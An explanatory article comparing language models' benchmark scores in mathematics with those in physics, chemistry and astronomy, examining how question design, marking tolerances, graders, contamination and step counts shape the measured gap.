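# Why language models score lower on scientific calculation than on mathematics

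## Mathematics tests, scientific calculation and how each is scored

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue or answer the text a user gives it. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For several years, the leading models have scored higher on benchmarks of mathematics than on those of scientific calculation. Scientific calculation problems ask for a number or formula about a physical, chemical or astronomical system and require facts or modelling choices beyond mathematics.

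In the summer of 2026, published scores were still much higher on research-level mathematics than on research-level physics. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, puts the best public models at about 90% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. But Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check the CritPt questions and marking, and the same model then scored 87.5% on the 54 of 70 problems that they kept. Part of the difference therefore comes from the tests' questions and marking.

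### The tests

The simplest mathematics tests come from school competitions. The 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has two sets of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can mark each answer by comparing two integers, and a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a testing platform that ran AIME and several harder contests. The researchers have since retired all of these, partly because the best models had come close to full marks and partly because they feared contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. The International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs and awards up to 42 points, also leaves little room to measure further improvement. *RedNote's AI model is first to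 achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported a perfect score in July 2026, a year after Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35.

FrontierMath is a research-level test run by Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the full set has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, the hardest tier. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may write and run Python code, and it submits its answer as a short program that returns an exact object, often an integer. According to He, who helped to write Tier 4, each answer had to be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more. This makes guessing impractical and means that nobody has to read a proof to score the answer. According to *First Proof* (2026), answers of this kind also suit reinforcement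 learning, training that rewards a model whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct.

Some mathematics tests do require a proof, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open problems from a public list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%.

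Science tests differ mainly in where their questions come from. Ansari and colleagues sort six physics benchmarks by source. UGPhysics (undergraduate exercises), PHYBench (problems up to olympiad difficulty) and PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) draw on existing exercises and examinations, so the material may be in a model's training data. Specialists wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of a broad test called Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt. Other tests extend beyond physics. SciBench has college-level physics and chemistry problems with numerical answers, while GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%.

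### The six steps of a scientific calculation

Ansari and colleagues write that physics requires skills beyond mathematics, such as modelling and deciding on appropriate assumptions. An example from astronomy is calculating the distance, in parsecs, to a star that has an apparent magnitude of 10 and an absolute magnitude of 5 and lies behind dust that dims it by 1 magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of brightness. Apparent magnitude is how bright the star looks from Earth, and absolute magnitude is how bright it would look from 10 parsecs away. A parsec is about 3.26 light-years. The solution has six steps.

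1. *Read the situation.* There is one star at an unknown distance, and there is dust in the way.
2. *Choose a model or law.* Light thins out with the square of the distance. In magnitudes, with a term A for the dust, this becomes m − M = 5 log₁₀(d / 10 pc) + A, where m is the apparent magnitude, M the absolute magnitude and d the distance.
3. *Supply constants and facts.* The 10 parsecs come from the definition of absolute magnitude, which the solver has to know. The question supplies A. A harder version would leave the solver to estimate it from the star's colour.
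4. *Fix units and conventions.* Magnitudes run backwards, with larger numbers for fainter stars. Dust therefore raises m, and A takes a plus sign.
5. *Calculate.* 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, and 4 / 5 = 0.8. Ten to the power 0.8 is 6.31, so d is 63.1 parsecs.
6. *Report the quantity asked for.* This is the distance in parsecs, 63. The difference m − M, which is 5, and the distance in light-years, 206, are both true of the star and both wrong as answers.

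A solver who ignores the dust gets 100 parsecs. One who gives A the wrong sign gets 158, and one who uses the natural logarithm instead of the base-10 one gets 22. The first two can do all their arithmetic correctly and still be wrong. The wrong answer alone is also not enough to identify the cause of the error. A solver who answers 100 parsecs may have overlooked the dust in the question, or may have noticed it and then recalled a formula that has no term for it.

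A mathematics test would more likely pose the problem as "solve 5 = 5 log₁₀(d / 10) + 1 for d". This equation already includes the law, the reference distance and the sign, so the model only has to read it, calculate and report the answer.

People who write mathematics tests try to make each question self-contained, with only one answer. For ArXivMath, a MathArena benchmark made from recent research papers, Dekoninck and colleagues require each question to include every definition and assumption needed to solve it without the paper. A model checks that the question is self-contained and has only one answer, and then a human reviews it. One question asks for the largest possible area of a certain set on the boundary of the unit ball in three dimensions, given conditions on harmonic functions on the ball. It is hard, but solving it doesn't require looking up a measured value or guessing the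 author's sign convention. Neither does solving a public FrontierMath sample question by the number theorist Ken Ono, reprinted by He. That question defines two functions by explicit formulas and specifies a prime number by a list of conditions, and its answer is an integer of about seventy digits.

The contrast is one of degree. Mathematics needs stored knowledge too, since nobody can understand Ono's problem without knowing what a class number is. A careful physicist can also state the law and the conventions in the question. If the author leaves them out, the question may not have a single answer. Ansari and colleagues found a CritPt problem about a magnetic lattice where two common ways of writing the spins give energies that differ by a factor of four. A model can also get everything right except the last step. One HLE-Physics problem concerned vacuum diagrams, which are pictures that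 physicists use to organise a calculation in quantum field theory, and asked for the sum of their symmetry factors. GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but each time it gave the sum of their reciprocals instead.

### How small failure rates compound

If an answer is right only when every step is right, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a right answer is the product of each step's chance of being right. For six steps at 98% each, that is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. For only three steps (reading, calculating and reporting), it is 0.98³, or about 94%.

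| Reliability of each step | Three steps | Six steps | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 20 |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 12 |
| 98% | 94% | 89% | 6 |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 1 |

By this arithmetic, a model can score lower on science than on mathematics even if no step is harder, because the science problems take more steps. Making each step more reliable is enough to narrow the gap, at least over the range in the table.

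Treating the failures as independent is a simplification. A model that misreads the situation will probably go on to choose the wrong law, so failures tend to occur together in the same problems. Accuracy would be 98% if all six kinds of failure fell on the same 2% of problems, and 88% if no two fell on the same problem, so the product rule gives a figure near the low end of the possible range. The formula also doesn't account for models catching a slip at a later step, for instance when a distance comes out negative. It shows how a difference in scores could arise, but evidence is needed to establish how much of the measured difference arose this way.

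### Scoring the answers

Language models do not give the same answer every time, so testers often ask each question several times. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a model tries three problems four times each, and solves the first problem four times, the second once and the third never. Its mean@4 is 5 out of 12, or 42%, and its pass@4 is 2 out of 3, or 67%.

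Pass@k can never be lower than mean@k on the same attempts, and it overstates how useful a model is to someone who can't tell which of its answers is correct. The gap between the two measures helps show whether a model's failures cluster on particular questions. On the HLE-Physics questions that survived expert review, Ansari and colleagues report a mean@4 of 78.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and a pass@4 of 91.4%. If the model had had the same 78.7% chance of answering every question correctly on each independent attempt, its pass@4 would have been 99.8%. Evidently, the model tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly.

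A benchmark compares each answer with a reference solution, which it treats as correct, and usually accepts a numerical answer that falls within a set margin, called the tolerance. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) allows 2% either way. For the star, any answer from 61.8 to 64.4 parsecs passes, so 63 is accepted and a rounded 60 is not. This rule works poorly for logarithmic quantities such as pH. One *IsoSci* problem asks for the pH of a weak acid, and the answer is 2.87. Two per cent of that is 0.057, which corresponds to an error of about 14% in the concentration of hydrogen ions. Close to pH 0, the permitted margin shrinks to almost nothing, and ordinary rounding can make a correct answer fail. When Abdaljalil and colleagues read 50 chemistry responses by hand, they found three that had failed because of differences in rounding.

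A rule-based grader is a program that compares an answer with the reference solution by fixed rules. It may test whether two formulas simplify to the same expression, or whether two numbers agree within the tolerance. It is cheap to run and consistent, but it can reject a right answer in an unfamiliar form, such as 206 light-years where the reference solution is 63 parsecs. A judge model is a second language model that decides whether the two answers are equivalent. MathArena used a rule-based parser until August 2026, when Dekoninck and colleagues replaced it with a judge model because the parser had grown brittle as the problems got harder. On earlier editions of ArXivMath, the judge model gave the correct verdict on 99.65% of responses. This suggests that it is reliable for mathematics, but doesn't show how well a judge model handles scientific answers, where it must also account for units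 and conventions.

### Why two benchmarks do not compare two subjects

The difference between a score on a mathematics test and a score on a physics test means little unless the two tests match in difficulty, format, tools and question quality, which they seldom do.

Answer format alone can affect scores more than the subject does. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% on ArXivMath, which requires only a final answer, and 35.8% on ArXivLean, which requires a proof that a computer can check. Both test research mathematics, yet the gap between the two scores is as large as many published gaps between mathematics and physics.

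The tools available to models also vary. MathArena now gives every model Python and a mathematics package but no internet access. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 had tools on the expert-written tests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. No model had tools on the tests from public sources.

Difficulty is harder to match because there is no common scale for it. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the difficulty of their questions statistically. They give each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d and a sharpness α. The predicted score is σ(α(θ − d)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This works well for filling gaps in a results table, but using it to match physics questions to mathematics questions would be circular. It rates questions as harder when models miss them more often, so any weakness in physics would be recorded as greater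 difficulty in the physics questions. A fair match needs an outside measure, such as the time experts need.

For Apex, a small set of competition problems, MathArena kept only problems that every model it tried had failed, so those models all scored zero at the start. A low score on a test made this way reflects the choice of problems as much as the difficulty of the subject.

Old questions distort scores in the opposite direction. The original *MathArena* paper (2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and found that many models scored 10% to 20% higher than expected on the older one, probably because of contamination. Faulty questions occur in both subjects. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, so comparing a corrected mathematics test with an uncorrected physics test would be unfair.

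The ranking of two models can depend on the test. Abdaljalil and colleagues ran two older OpenAI models on several science benchmarks. On the hardest part of GPQA, o3-mini scored 56% and GPT-4o-mini scored 37%, but on the team's own benchmark, IsoSci, o3-mini scored 37% and GPT-4o-mini scored 62%. The set-up may have contributed to this reversal, since the team capped response length, which probably affects a model that reasons at length the most, and about 23% of all calls in the study returned nothing valid.

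IsoSci shows what a matched comparison would involve. It has 144 pairs of problems from different sciences, and the two problems in each pair share a solution procedure but need different facts. One pair consists of finding the pressure of an ideal gas and finding the pH of that weak acid. Both are solved by recalling a formula, putting in the values and computing the result. Three judge models rated every pair on criteria that included equal difficulty. However, IsoSci covers physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, but not mathematics. A version that could measure the difference between mathematics and science would pair problems like the one about the star behind the dust with the equation for d alone.

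## Scores in mathematics and in physics since 2025

### The same models on both subjects

*DOoM* (Kuleshov, Kompanets and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on one set of Russian-language problems, 62% in mathematics and 38% in physics. About half of the mathematics problems come from school-level sources and most of the rest from olympiads, many of them run by universities. Of the physics problems, 88% come from school-level sources and 10% from the All-Russian Olympiad. A program scores each answer 1 or 0 by comparing it with the reference solution, first as a fraction, then as a whole number and finally as a mathematical expression.

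Every model scored higher in mathematics. These were some of the results in September 2025:

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.2% | 24.5% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.8% | 46.9% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3% | 46.9% | 16 |
| o4-mini | 86.8% | 45.9% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4% | 58.2% | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 91.0% | 50.0% | 41 |

The physics scores are all close to multiples of 1/98, so the physics set probably has about a hundred problems. With that many problems, chance could move a score of 50% by about ten points in either direction, which is much less than the difference between the strongest models' mathematics and physics scores.

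The gap in points between mathematics and physics scores grew as models improved. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the mathematics score rose by 48 points and the physics score by 26, though each roughly doubled. Part of the improvement came from reasoning models, which developers train to write out many intermediate steps before answering. Kuleshov and colleagues found that models that produced more tokens (words and fragments of words) tended to score higher, and that the correlation was stronger in mathematics (0.79) than in physics (0.60).

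Kuleshov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference in scores between the subjects, but they tested neither. One is that a physics problem requires more work before the mathematics starts, because the solver has to picture the situation, apply everyday knowledge of concepts such as friction and forces, and choose the right equations. The other is that text on the internet leans towards formal mathematics, in code, proofs and equations, so models get less practice in physics.

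Marking may also have lowered the physics scores. Physics answers are often decimals with units, and Kuleshov and colleagues do not mention allowing for rounding or converting units. Qwen2.5 72B scored 37.9% in mathematics but zero in physics, where the far smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 10.2%. The zero looks more like a problem with the format of the answers than ignorance of physics.

The physics scores also show signs of a ceiling. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored 46.9% in physics, although their mathematics scores ranged from 56% to 87%. None of the ten OpenAI models scored above 50.0% in physics. Scores would level off like this if the program could not mark many of the physics problems correctly, or if many of the problems were very hard. DOoM is therefore good evidence of a large difference in scores in 2025, but weaker evidence that all of the difference came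 from the models.

### Physics tests without a mathematics half

Other physics tests from early 2025 gave similarly low scores. *UGPhysics* (2025) has 5,520 text-only problems from undergraduate exercise books, each in Chinese and English. The best of 31 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 49.8%. The benchmark has no mathematics problems, so it allows only an indirect comparison between the subjects. Models with extra training in mathematics did only slightly better on it than their general-purpose counterparts, a smaller gain than such training brings in mathematics itself. In an analysis of o1-mini's mistakes, the main types were flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and misapplied knowledge, not slips in calculation.

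To allow for differences in units, the program that marked UGPhysics ignored the power of ten in a numerical answer and compared only the leading digits, with a tolerance of 1%. This let 55 milliseconds match 0.055 seconds, but an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand would also have passed.

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) had 57 new problems in high-energy theory and cosmology, ranging from undergraduate to research level. In February 2025, the models tested failed most of the research-level problems.

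Some olympiad scores were still low in August 2026. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 11,586 problems from the training materials of 15 prize-winning secondary-school students. Each problem has at least one diagram and a worked solution. Xu and colleagues tested 18 models in Chinese and English, and three judge models marked every response. Grok-4.2 came first with 33.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 28.1%. The students averaged 48.5%.

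A month earlier, a model had earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the PhysElite scores come from different models, and Xu and colleagues did not test the newest ones. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) already covers Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to the version in PhysElite. Most of the models had to interpret a diagram as well as do the physics.

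The ranking of models in PhysElite is odd, too. OpenAI's o3-mini, which accepts only text and so worked without the diagrams, came third with 26.2%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 (24.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (21.8%), which had them. The overall scores of the top four models are also two to three points higher than the averages of their scores in the five branches of physics, weighted by the number of problems in each. Small differences between models on this test therefore mean little.

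Xu and colleagues also had the judges mark the steps of each solution, with half marks for partly correct steps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.6% on steps and 28.1% on final answers. The models evidently got some steps right in problems where their final answers were wrong.

### Research-level problems in autumn 2026

By September 2026, the leading model had nearly reached full marks on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports a score of 97.6%, or about one miss in the tier's forty-odd problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0% and Claude Opus 5 73.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher, 87.5%, on the CritPt physics questions that survived expert review. The two tests are not matched in difficulty, but these scores do not suggest that the model was weaker in physics.

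A month later, GPT-6 Astra did just as well on new physics problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents (models with software that lets them use tools) on 50 unpublished research-level problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 (98%), at an average cost of $2.33 per problem.

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise in their fields. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors supplied unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Chandra and colleagues did not exclude problems that AI could solve, so the set is closer to a sample of ordinary research calculations than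 to a collection of problems that AI was known to fail.

One problem concerns a black string, a relative of a black hole that extends along an extra dimension. The task is to find the Page time, the moment when the entropy of the radiation stops growing. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The expected method is to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking care near the end points, where they become singular. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, the few other experts able to do it would have needed several days.

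The team rewrote questions with formula answers to have numerical answers, to avoid relying on a judge model. For example, one contributor asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical light particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The team added values for the strength of the interaction, the refractive index, the axion's speed and other quantities, and asked for the rate at two axion masses. In problems like this, the team also supplied values for irrelevant quantities. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two questions that did not specify a convention, and the marking key accepts each convention that the agents had used.

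The score of 98% depends on corrections to the reference solutions. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several more problems, then consulted the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with the model's. Chandra and colleagues do not state how many solutions were corrected. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so the score would have been 92% if three of these solutions had been left uncorrected and 88% if five had.

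The corrections are probably right. Most of the answers are long decimals or sequences of whole numbers, and an expert who redid the calculation would be unlikely to get the model's answer by chance. But experts seem to have rechecked only the problems where the model disagreed with the reference solution, so they could have missed errors that both shared. Such errors are possible because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. If "several" means at least three, the corrections also show that specialists got at least 6% of their own problems wrong.

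Chandra and colleagues ran every agent twice, once with web search and once without. The agents could write and run programs both times.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which every other agent also missed. The task is to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended answer involves some play on the terms of the question. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra missed three more problems, and it wrongly claimed that two of them were impossible.

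These scores are less precise than they look, because each comes from a single run. For a score of 49 out of 50, a standard confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 89% to almost 100%. Some problems also depend on each other. GLM 5.3 scored lower with web search than without it largely because an early sign error spread through a linked set of problems about the electronic structure of materials.

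The weaker agents often made mistakes before they began calculating. On the black-string problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Without web search, both models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash calculated lengths where the problem needed areas. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, has 43 problems that go beyond published work. On these, access to tools substantially reduced calculation errors but left the number of conceptual errors about the same.

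TheoPhysEval mostly tests whether an agent can adapt a known technique, which is only part of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that, by October 2026, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, but had made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. One reason they give is that calculations with checkable answers come late in physics research, after someone has built a theory and decided which question to study with it. In their experience, which they have not tested with measurements, agents are still poor at choosing interesting questions and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Comparing the two subjects directly at the research level would require a single test with open problems from both. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) is such a test, with 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics,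 each with the background needed to work on it.

### Mathematics and general ability

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, a statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and sharpness, much as MathArena's does for each question. To make an index for one subject, Epoch AI keeps those estimates and recalculates each model's ability using only that subject's benchmarks.

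Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has a mathematics index of 170, the highest of any model at the time, and a general index of 166. Its software engineering index is 164, three points below that of Claude Fable 5.1. By contrast, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Claude models' mathematics indices had been lower than their general ones, although the difference was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

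These indices cannot show whether mathematics is easier than physics for models. Epoch AI names mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity as subjects, but not physics. An index for physics would also only compare models with one another, because a weakness shared by all models would count as greater difficulty in the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's extra four points mean that its lead over other models is larger in mathematics than across all subjects. The results for Claude suggest that such strengths depend on the developer as well as the subject.

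### The comparisons by date

Newer models arrived in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises professional work, coding and computer use. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports the new models' results on Autoform-Hard, a set of 56 tasks that require research-level mathematics in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 tasks, while GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 48. Autoform-Hard has no physics counterpart, so these scores cannot be used to update the comparison between mathematics and physics.

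Of the comparisons below, only DOoM's is nearly matched. The two tests behind GPT-6 Astra's scores both have answers that are hard to guess and problems that would take a specialist hours or days, but they may still differ in difficulty.

| Date | Model | Mathematics | Physics | Matched? | Physics source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1-mini | – | 49.8% (UGPhysics) | No, physics only | *UGPhysics* |
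| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4% (DOoM) | 58.2% (DOoM) | Partly: same models and marking, but not difficulty | Kuleshov and colleagues |
| September 2025 | o4-mini | 86.8% (DOoM) | 45.9% (DOoM) | Partly, as above | Kuleshov and colleagues |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 87.5% (CritPt, after expert review) | No, same model on different tests | Ansari and colleagues |
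| August 2026 | Grok-4.2 | – | 33.7% (PhysElite, with diagrams) | No, physics only | Xu and colleagues |
| September and October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 98% with web search, 92% without (TheoPhysEval) | No, same model on different tests | Chandra and colleagues |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 87.5% (Autoform-Hard) | – | No, mathematics only | – |

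## Scores in chemistry, materials science and astronomy

Physics scores are a poor guide to how well models calculate in other sciences. Models do better in chemistry than in physics on some tests and worse on others. The gap between scores on two kinds of problem in the same science is often larger than the gap between two sciences' average scores.

### Astronomy

The International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with exams in theory, data analysis and observation. Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, gave five models the 49 theory problems and 8 data-analysis problems from the 2022 to 2025 exams. Each model had one attempt per problem and received the same sheet of constants and formulas as the students. Two former contestants who had since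 led national teams marked every answer by the official rules, which give partial credit and do not penalise the same mistake twice.

| Model | Theory | Data analysis | Theory: geometric and spatial | Theory: other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 88.5% | 76.1% | 90.4% |
| o3 | 77.5% | 67.7% | 64.2% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.7% | 54.8% | 52.8% | 77.1% |
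| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 47.9% | 52.4% | 70.3% |

On the theory exams, GPT-5 beat the best student in three of the four years, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in two. Almost every theory result would have earned a gold medal, but the threshold can be low. Gold requires 160% of the median student's score, and in 2025 the median on the theory exam was 19.6%, so 31.3% was enough.

Results on data analysis were more spread out. These problems involve working with long tables, reading values off plots and drawing new plots. GPT-5 scored higher on them than on theory, while the other four models scored 10 to 13 points lower. In 2025, GPT-5 would have ranked sixth among the students and Claude Sonnet 4 177th, with no medal.

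All five models scored lower on geometric and spatial problems, which made up about 37% of the theory problems and covered positions on the celestial sphere, trigonometry on a curved surface, vectors and systems of timekeeping. The models scored 52% to 79% on these problems, 13 to 25 points below their scores on the other theory problems. GPT-5 wrote equations that break basic rules of spherical trigonometry. All the models confused the tropical year, which follows the seasons, with the sidereal year, which follows the stars and is about 20 minutes longer. Most of the geometric and spatial problems describe the geometry clearly in words, so failure to read diagrams cannot be the whole explanation.

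Conceptual mistakes, such as misapplying a formula or taking a wrong approach, accounted for the most lost marks on theory questions. Conceptual and geometric mistakes together made up 60–70% of the marks lost, while calculation errors made up very few. Calculation errors mattered more in data analysis, where the official rules give many marks for filling in tables of computed values.

GPT-5 scored 90.4% on the non-geometric theory problems but 50% on DOoM's physics problems, which are mostly school-level. Partial credit probably explains some of the difference, since DOoM gave none.

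Contamination does not seem to have raised the theory scores much. The 2025 exam took place in August, at least five months after the models' training data ended, and GPT-5 scored 86.8% on it, slightly above its four-year average. Contamination is harder to rule out for data analysis, where every model scored below its own average in 2025, GPT-5 by 16 points. But there were only eight data analysis problems over the four years, so one hard problem could have caused the drops.

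All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The closest results for newer models come from *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of thirteen science contests. Fourteen models released between December 2025 and May 2026 together earned 76.8% of the available marks on its astrophysics questions. That figure pools strong and weak models, so it does not show how far the best ones have improved.

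### Chemistry calculations

*QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 350 chemistry problems with numerical answers, about 250 from existing benchmarks and the rest from university textbooks. Of the 24 models tested, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score over seven branches of chemistry, at 46.8%. If every problem counts equally, xAI's Grok-4 narrowly leads, with 49.7% to o3's 48.9%.

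| Branch | Problems | Average of 24 models | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 25 | 25.3% | 40.0% | GPT-oss-120B |
| Polymer | 12 | 27.1% | 37.5% | QwQ-32B |
| Biochemistry and organic | 25 | 29.8% | 54.7% | GPT-oss-120B |
| General | 16 | 30.4% | 50.0% | o3 and Grok-4 |
| Physical | 187 | 35.0% | 52.7% | Grok-4 |
| Quantum | 39 | 35.0% | 52.6% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Inorganic | 46 | 51.1% | 64.5% | o3 |

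Five different models lead or share the lead in at least one branch. Some of these leads mean little, because a single problem in polymer chemistry is worth eight points. The gap between inorganic chemistry and the other branches is harder to attribute to chance. Xie and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: training data covers the principles of inorganic chemistry better, and analytical problems such as titrations need several steps and some knowledge of laboratory procedure.

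When difficulty was first measured by question length, o3 scored 58.6% on easy problems, 43.2% on medium ones and 48.7% on difficult ones. Another model, Qwen3-Max, then rated each problem's difficulty from its content. With these ratings, o3's scores fell as difficulty rose, from 57.4% to 42.7% to 38.0%. Longer questions are evidently not always harder, perhaps because they give more of the information needed to solve them.

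Scores depended even more on the margin of error allowed in marking. o3 scored a little over 42% with a strict tolerance and over 80% with the loosest. Gemini 2.5 Flash doubled its score, from about 33% to about 66%. Many of the answers marked wrong under the strict tolerance were therefore close to the reference answers. Some probably differed only in rounding or in the value used for a constant, which most chemists would accept, but a loose tolerance also accepts real mistakes. A low score on QCBench therefore does not show that a model chose the wrong method.

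Xie and colleagues also marked the answers with xVerify, a small judge model, and some of the stronger models scored higher with it. xVerify only reads the finished answer, so the higher scores cannot be a sign that those models can correct themselves, which is how Xie and colleagues interpret them. In one of their examples, xVerify accepted −34.2 from Grok-4 when the reference solution was 34.2.

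Comparing QCBench with ChemBench, a broader test of chemical knowledge and reasoning, gives better evidence that calculation is a separate weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third on ChemBench with 62%, but 19th on QCBench with 27%. The two tests mark answers differently, which could explain some of the drop in its score, but less easily the drop in its rank.

*ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) has about 4,100 questions in four tiers: online quizzes, Indian textbooks for grades 9 and 10, textbooks for grades 11 and 12, and JEE Main, an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. Each tier contains both multiple-choice and numerical questions, so scores on calculation can be compared with scores on multiple choice. A numerical answer counts as right if it is within about 10% of the reference solution.

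Average scores were lower on the numerical questions in 13 of the 16 combinations of tier and branch. But multiple-choice questions reward guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest blindly, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives an estimate of how many answers it knew. These are the results for the JEE Main questions:

| Branch | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected for guessing | Numerical |
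|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 71.2% | 61.6% | 60.0% |
| Inorganic | 59.1% | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| Organic | 50.1% | 33.5% | 45.5% |
| Physical | 56.7% | 42.3% | 52.3% |

After the correction, numerical questions look no harder than multiple-choice ones, and in organic and physical chemistry they look easier. The correction is rough because a model can often rule out an option or two. The 10% tolerance is also generous, and the two sets of questions test different things. Still, the lower raw scores on numerical questions are not by themselves evidence that models are bad at calculating.

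The set-up also seems to have problems. Qwen3-8B scored 13.8% on the multiple-choice JEE Main questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the program probably failed to find an answer in many of the model's responses. The answer key is also sometimes wrong. It gives 2 moles as the amount of electrons in 2 moles of fluoride ions, but each ion has ten electrons, so the correct answer is 20 moles.

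Most of these chemistry results come from models that are now old. The strongest models in ChemPro are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which date from around the start of 2025. On multiple-choice questions, o1 scored 97% in the lowest tier and 76% in the highest. The newest models in QCBench, including Grok-4 and GPT-5-mini, date from the summer of 2025. Neither test includes a model from 2026.

### Several sciences in one test

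Tests that cover several sciences remove some of the differences in set-up. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published for OpenAI, contains two sets of text-only questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Former olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote the 100 short-answer questions in the Olympiad set. Scientists wrote the 60 questions in the Research set, 20 per subject, and each should take a researcher at least three to five hours. A judge model marks the Research answers out of ten, and seven points count as a success.

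GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. Models did best in chemistry on both sets. They did better in physics than in biology on the Olympiad set, but the reverse was true on the Research set.

Chemistry's lead is weak evidence that chemistry is easier for models than physics. Wang and colleagues tried draft questions on OpenAI's models and replaced or reworked those that the models answered well. If physics had been much easier for the models, this filtering would have removed more of the physics questions and left the hard ones. The ranking of the subjects therefore depends partly on how strict the filtering was in each.

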